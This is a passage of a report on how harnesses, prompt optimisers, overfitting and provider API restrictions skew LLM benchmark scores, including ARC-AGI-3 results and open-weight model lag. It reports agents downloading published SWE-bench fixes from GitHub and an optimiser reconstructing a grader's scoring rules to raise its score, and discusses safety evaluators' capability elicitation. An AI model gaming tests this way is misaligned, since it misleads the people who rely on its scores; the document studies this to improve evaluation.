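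With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest bugs and led in both runs, but its lead on the larger set was under 2 points. A customer can't assume a result like this will hold for another model, or even for easier tasks with the same model.

The harnesses differed more reliably in cost. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much per attempt as the cheapest. Claude Code cost 4.28 yuan per solved bug and OpenCode cost 1.36, with no detectable difference in how many bugs they solved. With Claude Opus 5.5, the gap in cost per attempt was under 10%.

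Some of the tokens a harness uses are instructions and tool definitions that it sends with every call: about 16,600 tokens for Claude Code, 7,000 for OpenCode and 800 for mini-SWE-agent. A harness that sends less of this text can still use more tokens overall. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens. It took 141 steps per bug, compared with 104 for Claude Code, and resent a growing history at each step.

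Other studies report much larger gaps. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results on a smaller version of SWE-bench Verified in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-Agent, a harness for fixing software, and 34% in HAL Generalist. GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%, respectively. A 34-point gap is too large to be luck. Liu and Han, however, compared three mature coding harnesses on coding tasks. Switching harnesses probably helps a customer little if their current one already suits the task, but could help a lot if it doesn't.

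How much the harness affects model rankings also depends on the task. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how well rankings of models agree across harnesses, with higher scores meaning more agreement. The score was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard and 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, where changing only the harness could change which model looked best.

### Luck in the best of many prompts

An optimiser makes the problem worse because it tries many candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose N prompts are equally good, and the score of each is off by a random error with standard deviation σ. The best-looking prompt then appears better than it is by

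$$\kappa_N\,\sigma$$

on average, where $\kappa_N$ is about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen. A model that solves half its tasks has an error of 5 points on a 100-task test, so the best of sixteen identical prompts would look about 9 points better than it is. This is the winner's curse. Testing all the prompts on the same tasks weakens it, because part of the error is then common to all of them.

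*Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (Marchenko and Somov, 2026) tested how much of a real gain this could explain. Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight Google model, had to decide whether online comments were toxic. The comments fell into eight groups by the identity they mentioned, such as a religion or race, and the score was the model's lowest accuracy on any group. The paper compared a starting prompt with 36 others, of which 25 came from optimisers such as GEPA and 11 were one-line edits.

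The best of the 36 prompts gained 1.9 points. Marchenko and Somov estimated how large the best gain would be from luck alone. They drew 4,000 random resamples of the test comments, adjusted the scores so that no prompt was truly better than the starting one, and recorded the best apparent gain in each resample. These gains averaged 2.7 points, more than the real search gained. On a second test, which asks whether one sentence contradicts another, the best gain was larger than chance could explain.

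This kind of score can also hide a real gain. On a multilingual toxicity test, one prompt improved accuracy in Amharic, initially the worst language, by 6.1 points. German then became the worst language, so the reported gain was only 2.4 points.

Marchenko and Somov also took four prompts whose gains had passed the statistical checks and tested them on GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-235B. None of the gains held on either model, and two of the prompts made results significantly worse on at least one of the models. Agrawal and colleagues, however, had found that GEPA's prompts for Qwen3 8B also helped GPT-4.1 mini, so a customer has to test whether gains carry over for each pair of models.

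### Simple methods as a baseline

GEPA's complexity may also make its gains look harder to get than they are. Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, compared it with a much simpler method. A model sees a few random training examples and writes a prompt. The prompt is kept if it beats the previous best on a small validation set of 15 to 50 examples. The method never analyses errors or combines prompts, and it is essentially the recipe behind APE, one of the early optimisers. Chen tested it on GEPA's original six tasks, and these are the scores with GPT-4.1 mini:

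| Task | Starting prompts | MIPROv2 | GEPA | Simple method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 36.1 | 55.0 | 65.0 | 59.0 |
| IFBench | 48.1 | 51.2 | 49.8 | 51.5 |
| HoVer | 40.3 | 47.3 | 49.7 | 54.7 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 83.6 | 90.1 | 94.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 40.0 | 46.7 | 48.0 | 48.0 |
| LiveBench mathematics | 55.8 | 57.3 | 64.2 | 59.5 |
| Average | 50.2 | 56.9 | 61.1 | 61.1 |

The simple method used an average of 1,761 rollouts per task, and GEPA used 3,936. GEPA kept a lead on HotpotQA, where a failed search leaves a trace that a model can learn from. Giving the simple method 6,120 rollouts on HotpotQA raised its score to 63.7, still below GEPA's 65.0. On HoVer, the simple method's first search used 620 rollouts and scored only 45.7, so the table shows a longer search that used about as many rollouts as GEPA. Most of these figures come from single runs, so the equal averages don't prove that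 the methods are equally good.

Chen's starting scores also differ from those in the original paper. With the starting prompts, Qwen3 8B scored 47.3% on AIME 2025 in Chen's tests and 27.3% in Agrawal and colleagues'. That 20-point difference is larger than any gain either paper reports for the model on this test. Different settings may explain it, but with differences this large, a gain is only meaningful when compared with a baseline from the same experiment.

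Dumitrescu, Rusu and colleagues (2026), in *Simplicity is Enough*, replaced GEPA's search with a single agent that reads failures, edits the prompts and tests them again. They work for UiPath, which sells agent software. With GPT-4.1 mini as both optimiser and target, average results over five runs were too close to tell apart on five of the six tasks, and GEPA led on the sixth, PUPA, by 93.0% to 91.4%. At list prices, the six searches cost $17.40 with the agent and $64.50 with GEPA.

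The gaps were larger on tasks from real businesses, with GPT-5 as both optimiser and target. On product questions, the original prompts scored 83.7%, GEPA's 73.3% and the agent's 92.6%. On insurance claims, GEPA's prompts scored 90.3% and the agent's 80.2%. The agent had made an early edit instructing the model to reply in plain text instead of using the tool that submits its answer, and it built every later version on that one. GEPA keeps several candidates, so it can go back to another.

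Dumitrescu and colleagues then gave the optimiser only the overall score, without the individual failures. With GPT-5 as the optimiser and GPT-4.1 mini as the target, scores on four public benchmarks fell by at most 2 points. On a meeting-scheduling task, the score fell from 71.1% to 36.1%, below the original prompts' 51.4%. The researchers suspect that GPT-5 already has knowledge of what works on well-known benchmarks. If so, public benchmarks can exaggerate how much an optimiser would help on a company's own task, particularly when the optimiser gets little feedback.

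Some searches find no improvement. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested six optimisers on chess puzzles with eight models, three times each, and none raised GPT-5.6's average score.

### Overfitting to the examples

*The Optimizer Is the Agent* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tried to improve GPT-4.1 mini's prompt for AIME problems by adding advice on particular areas of mathematics. Accuracy on the training problems rose from 60% to 66.7%. When the agent checked the new prompt on the validation problems, accuracy was 50.2%, slightly below the original prompt's 51.1%.

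There were 45 validation problems with five attempts at each, so the drop is about two answers out of 225. A drop that small doesn't show that the advice did harm, but the training gain didn't carry over. The agent noted that adding such advice hurt generalisation and spent the rest of the search simplifying the prompt. When it rescored its best prompt on HotpotQA, the result was 4.2 points lower, and it then decided to trust only consistent improvements of 3 to 5 points.

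The choice of validation examples can matter more than their number. Chen ran the simple method on AIME with Qwen3 8B and three validation sets:

| Validation problems | Score on validation problems | Score on test problems |
|---|---|---|
| First 15 in the file | 73.3% | 46.0% |
| Random 15 | 66.7% | 55.3% |
| All 45 | 55.6% | 53.3% |

The prompt that looked best scored lowest on the test, slightly below the unmodified prompt's 47.3%. On LiveBench's mathematics problems, a longer search raised the validation score and lowered the test score. *EMHO* (2026), which searches for better harnesses for robot-like agents, reports the same pattern in several runs, with later versions keeping or improving their score on the search tasks while the held-out score stalled or fell.

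Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how much scores are inflated on the examples used to select a prompt. They had Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep each version that scored better on a fixed set of examples, then estimated the true score on 600 held-out examples. The final score on the selection set was 13 to 20 points above the held-out score when the set had 16 examples, and 1 to 5 points above when it had 256. With 16 validation examples, GEPA's validation score overstated the gain by up to 26 points and MIPROv2's by up to 7.

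A prompt can be good even if its score is misleading. Using more examples to choose between prompts produced better final instructions on a question-classification test, but not on GSM8K's school math problems. Stricter rules for accepting a new version also did no better than keeping whichever version scored higher. Hu and Tang recommend scoring the first and last versions on 64 examples not used in the search. The estimates are then right on average, but any single one is still off by about 6 points.

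Agrawal and colleagues scored their final prompts on separate test sets, so their main results avoid this problem, but the Terminal-Bench results from Meta-Harness and StateM do not.

### Learning the marking rules

A held-out set doesn't help if the scorer can be fooled, because the same trick works on new examples. GEPA's 14-point gain with GPT-6 in Yang and Li's tests came partly from such a trick. The task was financial analysis, and a program scored each answer for accuracy and form. GEPA received a breakdown of the marks for failed answers and used it to reconstruct some of the scoring rules. The prompt it wrote required a summary in one of two exact templates, listed the metrics to name, and warned that violations would score zero.

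Yang and Li deleted that section and scored the prompt again, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Prompt | Score | Gain over the starting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 70.4 | none |
| GEPA's prompt | 84.4 | 14.0 |
| GEPA's prompt without the scoring rules | 80.9 | 10.5 |

The researchers attribute the missing 3.5 points to the scoring rules and the remaining 10.5 to better instructions. Accuracy alone rose from 41% with the starting prompt to 62% with the shortened one, so most of the gain looks real.

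The paper also gives GEPA's prompt a score of 89.1, which would make the gain nearly 19 points instead of the reported 14. It doesn't explain the difference, but a 14-point gain matches the score of 84.4 from the deletion test. If both scores are for the same prompt, they differ by 4.7 points, more than the 3.5 points attributed to the scoring rules, so that split is uncertain.

Whether learning a test's rules counts as cheating depends on where the rules came from. If a company's software needs summaries in one of two templates, a prompt that specifies those templates is an improvement, and the company could have written the rule itself. If the templates were only a convenient way to grade the test, the higher score doesn't help the company.

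Agents can also pass a benchmark task by looking up the answer. SWE-bench consists of real bugs whose fixes are public, and the agents in Liu and Han's early runs had internet access. The DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the fix from GitHub in 312 of 439 attempts, or 71%. They passed 96% of those attempts, compared with 71% of the attempts in which they never used the network. Claude models downloaded the fix in only 4 of 445 attempts. Liu and Han discarded all these results and cut off internet access for the runs they reported.

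### When another model answers

A comparison also fails if the two scores come from different models. Many customers reach models through a gateway, a service that offers several companies' models through one API. Yang and Li found that during an outage their gateway had silently sent requests for GPT-6 to an unnamed fallback model, which affected five of their results. They also found that an endpoint sold as an independent frontier model was qwen3.8-flash, the model they were already testing. One prompt scored exactly 66.65 on both.

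A customer who tested an old prompt on GPT-6 and a new one during the outage would have attributed the difference to the prompt. Yang and Li then checked the model name in every response and stopped the run if it was wrong, which caught three more substitutions in later runs. The check works only if the gateway reports the correct name, and it may miss changes a provider makes to a model without renaming it. Rerunning the old prompt alongside the new one helps in those cases.

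### What this means for safety evaluators

Safety evaluators test whether a model could help someone do serious harm, such as break into computer systems. Outsiders can work on prompts and harnesses for a closed model once it is on sale, so evaluators do the same to find out what a determined outsider could get from it. This is called capability elicitation. Customers mainly need to avoid overestimating a gain, but an evaluator who underestimates one may call a dangerous model safe.

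The measured gain from a new harness can depend heavily on how many attempts the model gets. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, searched for better harnesses with Meta-Harness and ran the old and new ones up to 128 times on each task. On LawBench, which asks for the criminal charges in a case, the new harness raised GPT-OSS-20B's score by 25 points with one attempt. With 64 attempts, the old harness solved 53% of cases at least once and the new one solved 56%. The new harness mostly made the model more reliable on cases it could already solve. Someone who can recognise a correct answer could have solved nearly as many cases by running the old harness 64 times.

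More attempts don't always make up for a poor harness. One HotpotQA question asked about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original harness repeated the question as its second search and never found the right page in 128 attempts. The new harness searched for the name it had just found, and Qwen3 8B answered correctly 122 times out of 128. An evaluator who had tested only the original harness would have concluded that the model couldn't answer the question.

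Even with the best harness, a run of failures leaves some doubt. If a model fails n independent attempts in a row, its true success rate p could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as the value that satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

For 128 failures that is 2.3%. At that rate, an outsider who made 200 attempts would have about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. This matters less when a failed attempt has consequences, such as alerting the owner of the system under attack.

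The result of a search also depends on the starting harness. Ursekar and colleagues' searches from an empty harness produced harnesses that scored well below good public ones, so an evaluator whose own search finds no improvement should try the public ones before concluding that the model has reached its limit.

Evaluators also have to treat overfitting differently than customers do. A customer wants a prompt that works on next month's cases, so a gain that disappears on held-out examples is worthless to them. But an attacker may care about a single target and can tune a harness to it for as long as the target gives useful feedback. Held-out tasks measure how well a harness works in general, so they can understate what an attacker could do to one particular system.

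Some errors make a model look more dangerous than it is. An agent that solves a hacking exercise by downloading a published solution may be unable to attack a system for which none has been published. Evaluators can block internet access, as Liu and Han did, but an outsider's agent would normally have it. Evaluators could instead allow internet access and use new exercises with no published solutions.

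## What the provider withholds, and what it costs users

The methods an outsider can use on a closed model depend on how much of the model's workings the provider exposes. The table lists the main methods by the access they need and shows whether Anthropic offers that access for Claude Opus 5.5, a recent closed model.

| Method | How it works | Access it needs | On Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
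| Prompting | The user writes better instructions or adds examples and documents | Text alone | Yes |
| Voting | The harness asks the same question several times and returns the commonest answer | Text alone, though control of sampling helps | Yes, at the default randomness |
| Proxy-tuning | A small fine-tuned model shifts the large model's choice of each token | Token probabilities and control of sampling | No |
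| Constrained decoding | A program rules out any next token that would break a required format | Control of sampling | Only through Anthropic's own feature |
| Prefilling | The user writes the opening of the answer and the model continues it | Control of sampling | No |
| Prompt search from traces | Another model reads how the first one reasoned and rewrites the prompt | Readable reasoning | With summaries of the reasoning at best |
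| Activation steering | The user adds numbers to the model's internal calculation while it runs | Internal activations | No |
| Soft prompts | Training finds lists of numbers that take the place of words in the prompt | Weights | No |

Proxy-tuning gets some of the effect of fine-tuning without changing the large model. The customer fine-tunes a small open-weight model and runs it next to an untuned copy. At each step the harness takes the large model's probability for every possible next token t and multiplies it by the ratio of the two small models' probabilities:

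$$q(t) \propto p_\theta(t)\,\frac{p_{+}(t)}{p_{-}(t)},$$

where $p_+$ comes from the tuned small model and $p_-$ from the untuned one. Suppose the large model gives "yes" 60% and "no" 40%, the untuned small model gives each 50%, and the tuned one gives 20% and 80%. The products are 0.24 and 0.64, so after rescaling the system says "no" 73% of the time. The harness needs probabilities for the whole vocabulary, and it has to pick each token itself. An API that returns finished text allows neither.

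Activation steering works on activations, the numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. A researcher can record them while the model reads polite messages and again while it reads rude ones, then subtract one average from the other to get a vector v. Adding a multiple of v to the activations h as the model answers,

$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

makes the answer more polite, or ruder if α is negative. Soft prompts leave the weights unchanged but still need access to them, because training has to calculate how each number in the prompt affects the model's error, and that calculation runs back through every layer.

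### Settings that providers have removed

When providers withdrew fine-tuning, they cut off access to the weights. Over the same months, they also removed smaller controls that customers had used with every request.

One of these was temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At temperature τ, the sampler raises each token's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to 100%. If three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, they become 78%, 20% and 2% at τ = 0.5, and 47%, 33% and 19% at τ = 2. Two related settings, top-p and top-k, discard the least likely tokens before the sampler picks one.

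According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, any non-default value for these settings has returned an error since Claude Opus 4.7. AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7* gives that model's release date as 16 April 2026. Prefilled answers had already stopped working with Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 also stopped returning reasoning text by default, and customers who ask for it get a summary.

Google made similar changes to its cheaper models. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* (2026) lists them under 21 July. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore custom values for temperature, top-k and top-p. Both models return an error if the customer sets a penalty for repeated words or ends the request with a model turn, which is how customers prefill an answer.

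According to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*, the reseller silently ignores the sampling settings that Anthropic's own API rejects. This is worse than an error for anyone running an experiment, because a researcher who sets the temperature to zero through OpenRouter gets ordinary randomness and no warning.

Customers lost less repeatability than it seems, because a temperature of zero never guaranteed identical outputs, as Anthropic points out, and Yang and Li saw scores drift at that setting. Voting over several answers still works, but a builder who wants more varied answers now has to vary the prompt. For fixed formats such as JSON, Anthropic suggests structured outputs in place of prefilling. The provider then enforces the format, so customers can only use the kinds of constraint it supports.

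Some uses of prefilling have no replacement. Ariel and colleagues used it to stop models from reasoning before they answered, and nobody outside Anthropic can run that test on a current Claude model.

Anthropic removed two more controls in Opus 5.5, according to its *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*. Users can no longer turn reasoning off, and a harness can no longer force the model to call a tool. Anthropic advises saying in the prompt when the tool applies. A company whose agent must check a customer's account before answering could previously guarantee that step in code. Now it must either instruct the model in the prompt to check the account and verify that it did, or query the account itself and put the result in the prompt.

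Anthropic has also added controls. Customers can choose among five levels of effort, which affect how long the model reasons. They can also set a token budget for a whole job, and the model receives a running countdown. These controls are useful, but they only influence the model's decisions, whereas the old settings acted directly on its output.

### Two settings that tripled a score

Losing the model's memory of its own reasoning has hurt users most, and the best evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small turn-based puzzle games that come with no instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and their score depends on how many actions they need compared with a human baseline. Some games are public, but the nonprofit ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, scores commercial models on a semi-private set that it shares only with the providers' APIs.

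GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's strongest model, scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private set in July 2026. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the harness. After each move, ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only a record of past moves with brief notes. When the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. The model therefore had to work out the game again at every turn, with less and less of the evidence.

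Suppose a model needs 3,000 tokens of reasoning to work out a game's rules and 400 more to choose each move. Over 200 moves, it writes 680,000 tokens if it works out the rules again each time. If it keeps its conclusions, it writes 83,000, about an eighth as many, and is less likely to change its interpretation of the rules partway through.

OpenAI kept the model's reasoning between moves and summarised long histories (compaction) instead of dropping the oldest messages. With these two settings changed, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public set of 25 games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

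OpenAI ran this test on its own model and reported the combined effect of both settings, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. It also can't be reliably compared with rival models' scores. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3%, which is from the public games, with 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, which is from the leaderboard and its semi-private games. ARC Prize considers the public games harder, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on them in ARC Prize's harness (13.3%, against 7.8% on the semi-private games), so scores on one set can't be safely converted into scores on the other.

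The Decoder also reports a dispute about whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older type of API that lacked features Anthropic's API already had. Chollet replied that harnesses built for the benchmark are off limits but that general settings open to every API user are fair. He accepted that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity issue", but considered this tolerable if testers report the settings and the cost.

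### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

In September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next flagship both ways. The standard harness gives every provider's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The provider adapter uses the provider's own features, which for OpenAI means keeping the hidden reasoning and compacting long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and costs on the semi-private set, by how much reasoning the tester requested:

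| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

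The adapter added 36 to 81 points and cut the cost by between a third and 60%. Across both sets and all effort levels, ARC Prize found 167 combinations of game and effort that the model solved in both harnesses. On those, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and finished about 3.7 times faster.

The most expensive run in each harness used no reasoning, although more reasoning effort usually costs more. A model that plans badly probably makes more moves, and every move means another request. The dip at low effort in the standard harness may be chance, because ARC Prize runs each setting only once. Repeats would be expensive, since every run in the table cost more than $10,000, the most that ARC Prize's published policy allows for one run.

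The bottom row is the most informative because reasoning effort was set to none, which should leave little or no private reasoning for the adapter to keep. The score still rose from 35.2% to 96.7%, so most of the gain in that row probably came from keeping the conversation and compacting it. This helps users who can't access the hidden reasoning, because a harness can keep a conversation without the provider's help.

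OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the 99.9% score in its opening paragraph, and many news reports compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own coverage did so and points out that the two scores come from different harnesses. The fair comparison is in the standard harness, where GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. By that measure, the new model accounts for 55 of the 92 points and the adapter for the other 37. The split might be different if ARC Prize had run GPT-5.6 Sol with the adapter on the same games.

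At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize said that Astra "represents meaningful progress towards generalization" but didn't claim that the model was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

The gap between harnesses persisted with the models that came out in the autumn. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives standard-harness scores for three of them, and the higher figures match those in ARC Prize's *Results*:

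| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 is presumably an adapter score, but ARC Prize's list gives one figure per model and doesn't name the harness. GPT-6.2 Astra scores highest of the three with an adapter, while Claude Fable 5.2 scores highest without one. A customer choosing a model from the list alone would see three nearly equal scores and miss a 31-point spread in the standard harness.

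These gaps are far larger than the small ones Liu and Han found between production coding harnesses. But coding harnesses already carry the conversation forward. ARC Prize's standard harness mostly relies on the model's notes for that, so the adapter adds a basic feature that was missing.

### Why ARC Prize reports both scores

ARC Prize now publishes both results because it thinks they measure different things. In the standard harness, every model works under the same conditions. The model receives everything it needs to solve the game but has to decide for itself what to write down, which ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to do. The adapter score measures how well a model does with the memory features its provider built for it, which is how most people use it.

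In the standard harness, Astra kept notes in a shorthand it invented for each game, such as "retract10 to2" for a change to one of the game's mechanisms. It recorded positions, rules and unfinished plans in the same way. It scored 62.7%, so it could do much of the job from its own notes, though at greater cost and with many more failures.

The standard harness nominally treats all models alike, but OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so removing that reasoning tests them under unusual conditions. The adapter differs between providers, so a high score may reflect good engineering around the model as much as the model itself. The adapter score is more useful to a company that will build on one provider's API and use all its features. If a company's software moves work between providers, the standard score is closer to the performance it will get.

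### Reasoning that users can keep but not read, edit or move

Customers can easily keep GPT-5.6's reasoning between requests by passing the identifier of the previous response with each new request. OpenAI's server then restores the reasoning that went with that response. TNW notes that the adapter uses only documented features available to any developer. But customers never see the reasoning, which ARC Prize describes as opaque.

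According to Anthropic's documentation, each response contains one or more thinking blocks, which by default hold only a signature, with no readable text. The harness stores these blocks and sends them back with the next request. The API returns an error if the harness has edited or reordered the blocks, or dropped only some of them. Customers who ask for a readable version receive a summary, and the model may refuse if prompted to write out its internal reasoning in the answer. Anthropic still bills the hidden tokens as output.

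Since Opus 5.5, each block also works only in its own conversation. The API checks whether the system prompt, the tools or any earlier message has changed since the model wrote the block, and a change may cause an error. A harness that cleans up old tool results or rewrites its instructions mid-job can therefore invalidate the reasoning that came after them. Anthropic advises adding new instructions at the end of the conversation and leaving the earlier text unchanged. Customers who need to shorten a history can request a signed summary from Anthropic, which keeps the remaining blocks valid under certain conditions.

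Switching between Anthropic's own models can also lose the reasoning. Opus 5.5 can read reasoning blocks from Opus 5, but Opus 5 can't read blocks from Opus 5.5. Claude Fable 5.2 can read them only on Anthropic's own API and on one version of Google's cloud service. When a model can't read a block, the API removes it and the request still succeeds. The customer finds out only by switching on a test feature that reports the removal.

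Suppose a company runs a long agent job on Opus 5.5 and hands routine steps to the cheaper Haiku 5.5. Haiku starts each of those steps without Opus's reasoning, and the company gets no error message. The company could have Opus write a short handover note before each switch, which Haiku can read because it is ordinary text.

Other companies' models can't use these blocks, so a product that switches providers keeps only the visible record of messages, tool results and any notes. A model in ARC Prize's standard harness is in a similar position. The more a product depends on hidden state, the more it loses in a move, even if its prompts and code transfer perfectly. Providers have a commercial motive for hiding reasoning, since a competitor could train its own model on the text.

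Hidden reasoning also weakens prompt optimisers such as GEPA, which learn from the full trace of each attempt. With a current Claude model, the optimiser would have only summaries of the reasoning. It could still read error messages, tool calls and answers, so the loss would be greatest on tasks where a mistake in the reasoning doesn't show up in any of these.

### Memory that the user owns

A harness can avoid most of these restrictions by keeping the history itself. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness that did this with Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.16% on ARC Prize's leaderboard. A runner program writes the game board to one text file and appends every move to another. The model searches these files, writes and runs small scripts to test its ideas, and puts its next moves in a third file. The runner plays the moves, records the results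 and calls the model again. The published code creates a new agent for each batch of moves, so the model's memory of the game is mainly in those files, all of which the user can read, edit or copy.

The 99.95% is the vendor's figure for its own product. Strands Agents doesn't name the task set, but its post mentions 25 games, which matches the public set. The 30.16% it uses for comparison comes from the semi-private games, so the two numbers don't measure the same thing. The Strands harness also gave Opus 5 a command line and the ability to run code, which neither models in ARC Prize's standard harness nor its human testers had. Strands Agents says developers use the same harness in production, but the published code includes the game's action names and follows PRO-LONG, a research harness that ARC Prize tried out as an early testing partner. Under Chollet's rule, this knowledge of the benchmark's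 format would disqualify the harness from the official leaderboard.

Even so, a model that clears all 25 public games this way evidently doesn't need its provider's hidden state to remember what it has learnt. Other reports support this. According to TNW, Nvidia built a harness that took Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG and found that it wrote its own tools for each game. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program for finding routes, then added one for combat, one for moving patrols, and one to check its predictions against what happened. Strands Agents cites research on PRO-LONG in which searching an outside log used between a sixth and a quarter of the billed tokens of specialised harnesses with similar scores.

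ARC-AGI-3 suits this approach unusually well. Its games are deterministic, the whole board fits in a text file, and a script can test a theory about the rules in seconds. In customer service or legal work, many of a model's intermediate conclusions are harder to put in a file or check with a program, so the provider's stored reasoning may help more there.

With an open-weight model, users can keep the hidden state as well. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry in ARC Prize's competition, which bars internet access and limits the hardware. The entry ran Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model with 176 billion weights, on one graphics card for nine hours. As in the Strands harness, the agents kept files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts. But Frieder also modified the software that serves the model so that it preserved each session's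 state between tool calls and recorded every token with the probability the model had given it. Frieder could use these records to train the model further by reinforcement learning, and one of the selected entries switched to the trained weights after six hours.

Frieder's best entry scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. The competition's limits make that score hard to compare with those of commercial models, and Frieder credits the result to a combination of many design choices. Using the session state and token probabilities and changing the weights all required access that no customer of GPT-6.2 or Claude Opus 5.5 has.

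## Choosing between an API-only and an open-weight model

Besides access to a model's internals, a builder has to weigh the model's quality, its cost at the expected volume, how long it will stay available, where the data goes and who keeps the system running. A company can pay a hosting service for each request to an open-weight model, and so get an open model's price without hiring anyone to run servers.

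### How far behind the open-weight models are

At the start of December 2026, the best open-weight model trailed the best closed ones by about three months, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Raschka takes an open-weight model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a scale built to compare models over time, and finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched or beaten it. On 3 December the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 had since raised the highest closed-model score to 368.

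Measured this way, the lag grows by a day each day until a better open model is released. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind in December. Earlier releases show no steady trend. On their release days, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95.

A lag in days doesn't measure how much worse a model is. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports scores from a different Artificial Analysis index on 23 October, when the model reached Moonshot's own API. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher than Kimi, with 58 points to Kimi's 55, while Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53. On its own broad index, the research group Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 and an average gap of 8 points, which is about the difference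 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Open-weight models are further behind in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of Epoch AI's index built from cybersecurity tests. The best open-weight model in October, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160. GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March and GPT-5.5 had scored 162 in April, so GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the closed models. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026) warn in *The Epoch Brief* that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

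Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar range with a different method. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave models 70 short security tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. In a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. AISI measures the lag at the open model's release, while Epoch AI measures it on the day of the comparison. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), so its lag by AISI's method would be four to five months, and the two estimates roughly agree.

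A security company can't choose an open-weight model by its general score alone. Moonshot, for example, deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before releasing its weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

For most companies, the results on private benchmarks are more worrying, because nobody can have trained on those tests and a company's own work resembles them. *How far behind are open models?* compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. Epoch AI also tried six models on 11 tasks from its staff's jobs, such as designing graphics and drafting short research reports. No model was reliable enough, but Mantell and Stewart report that the closed models did best on well-defined work like coding, while the open-weight models struggled even there. Each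 model had one attempt per task, and the trial probably came too early to include Kimi K3.1 Pro.

How much a lag of a few months matters depends on the job. If a closed model could do it in the summer, an open-weight one can probably do it by the winter. Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models, describes a permanent chase in which closed models make new tasks possible and open ones then make them cheap. Training an open-weight model on a narrow job can also close much of the gap, as Composer 2.5 and Fin Apex suggest.

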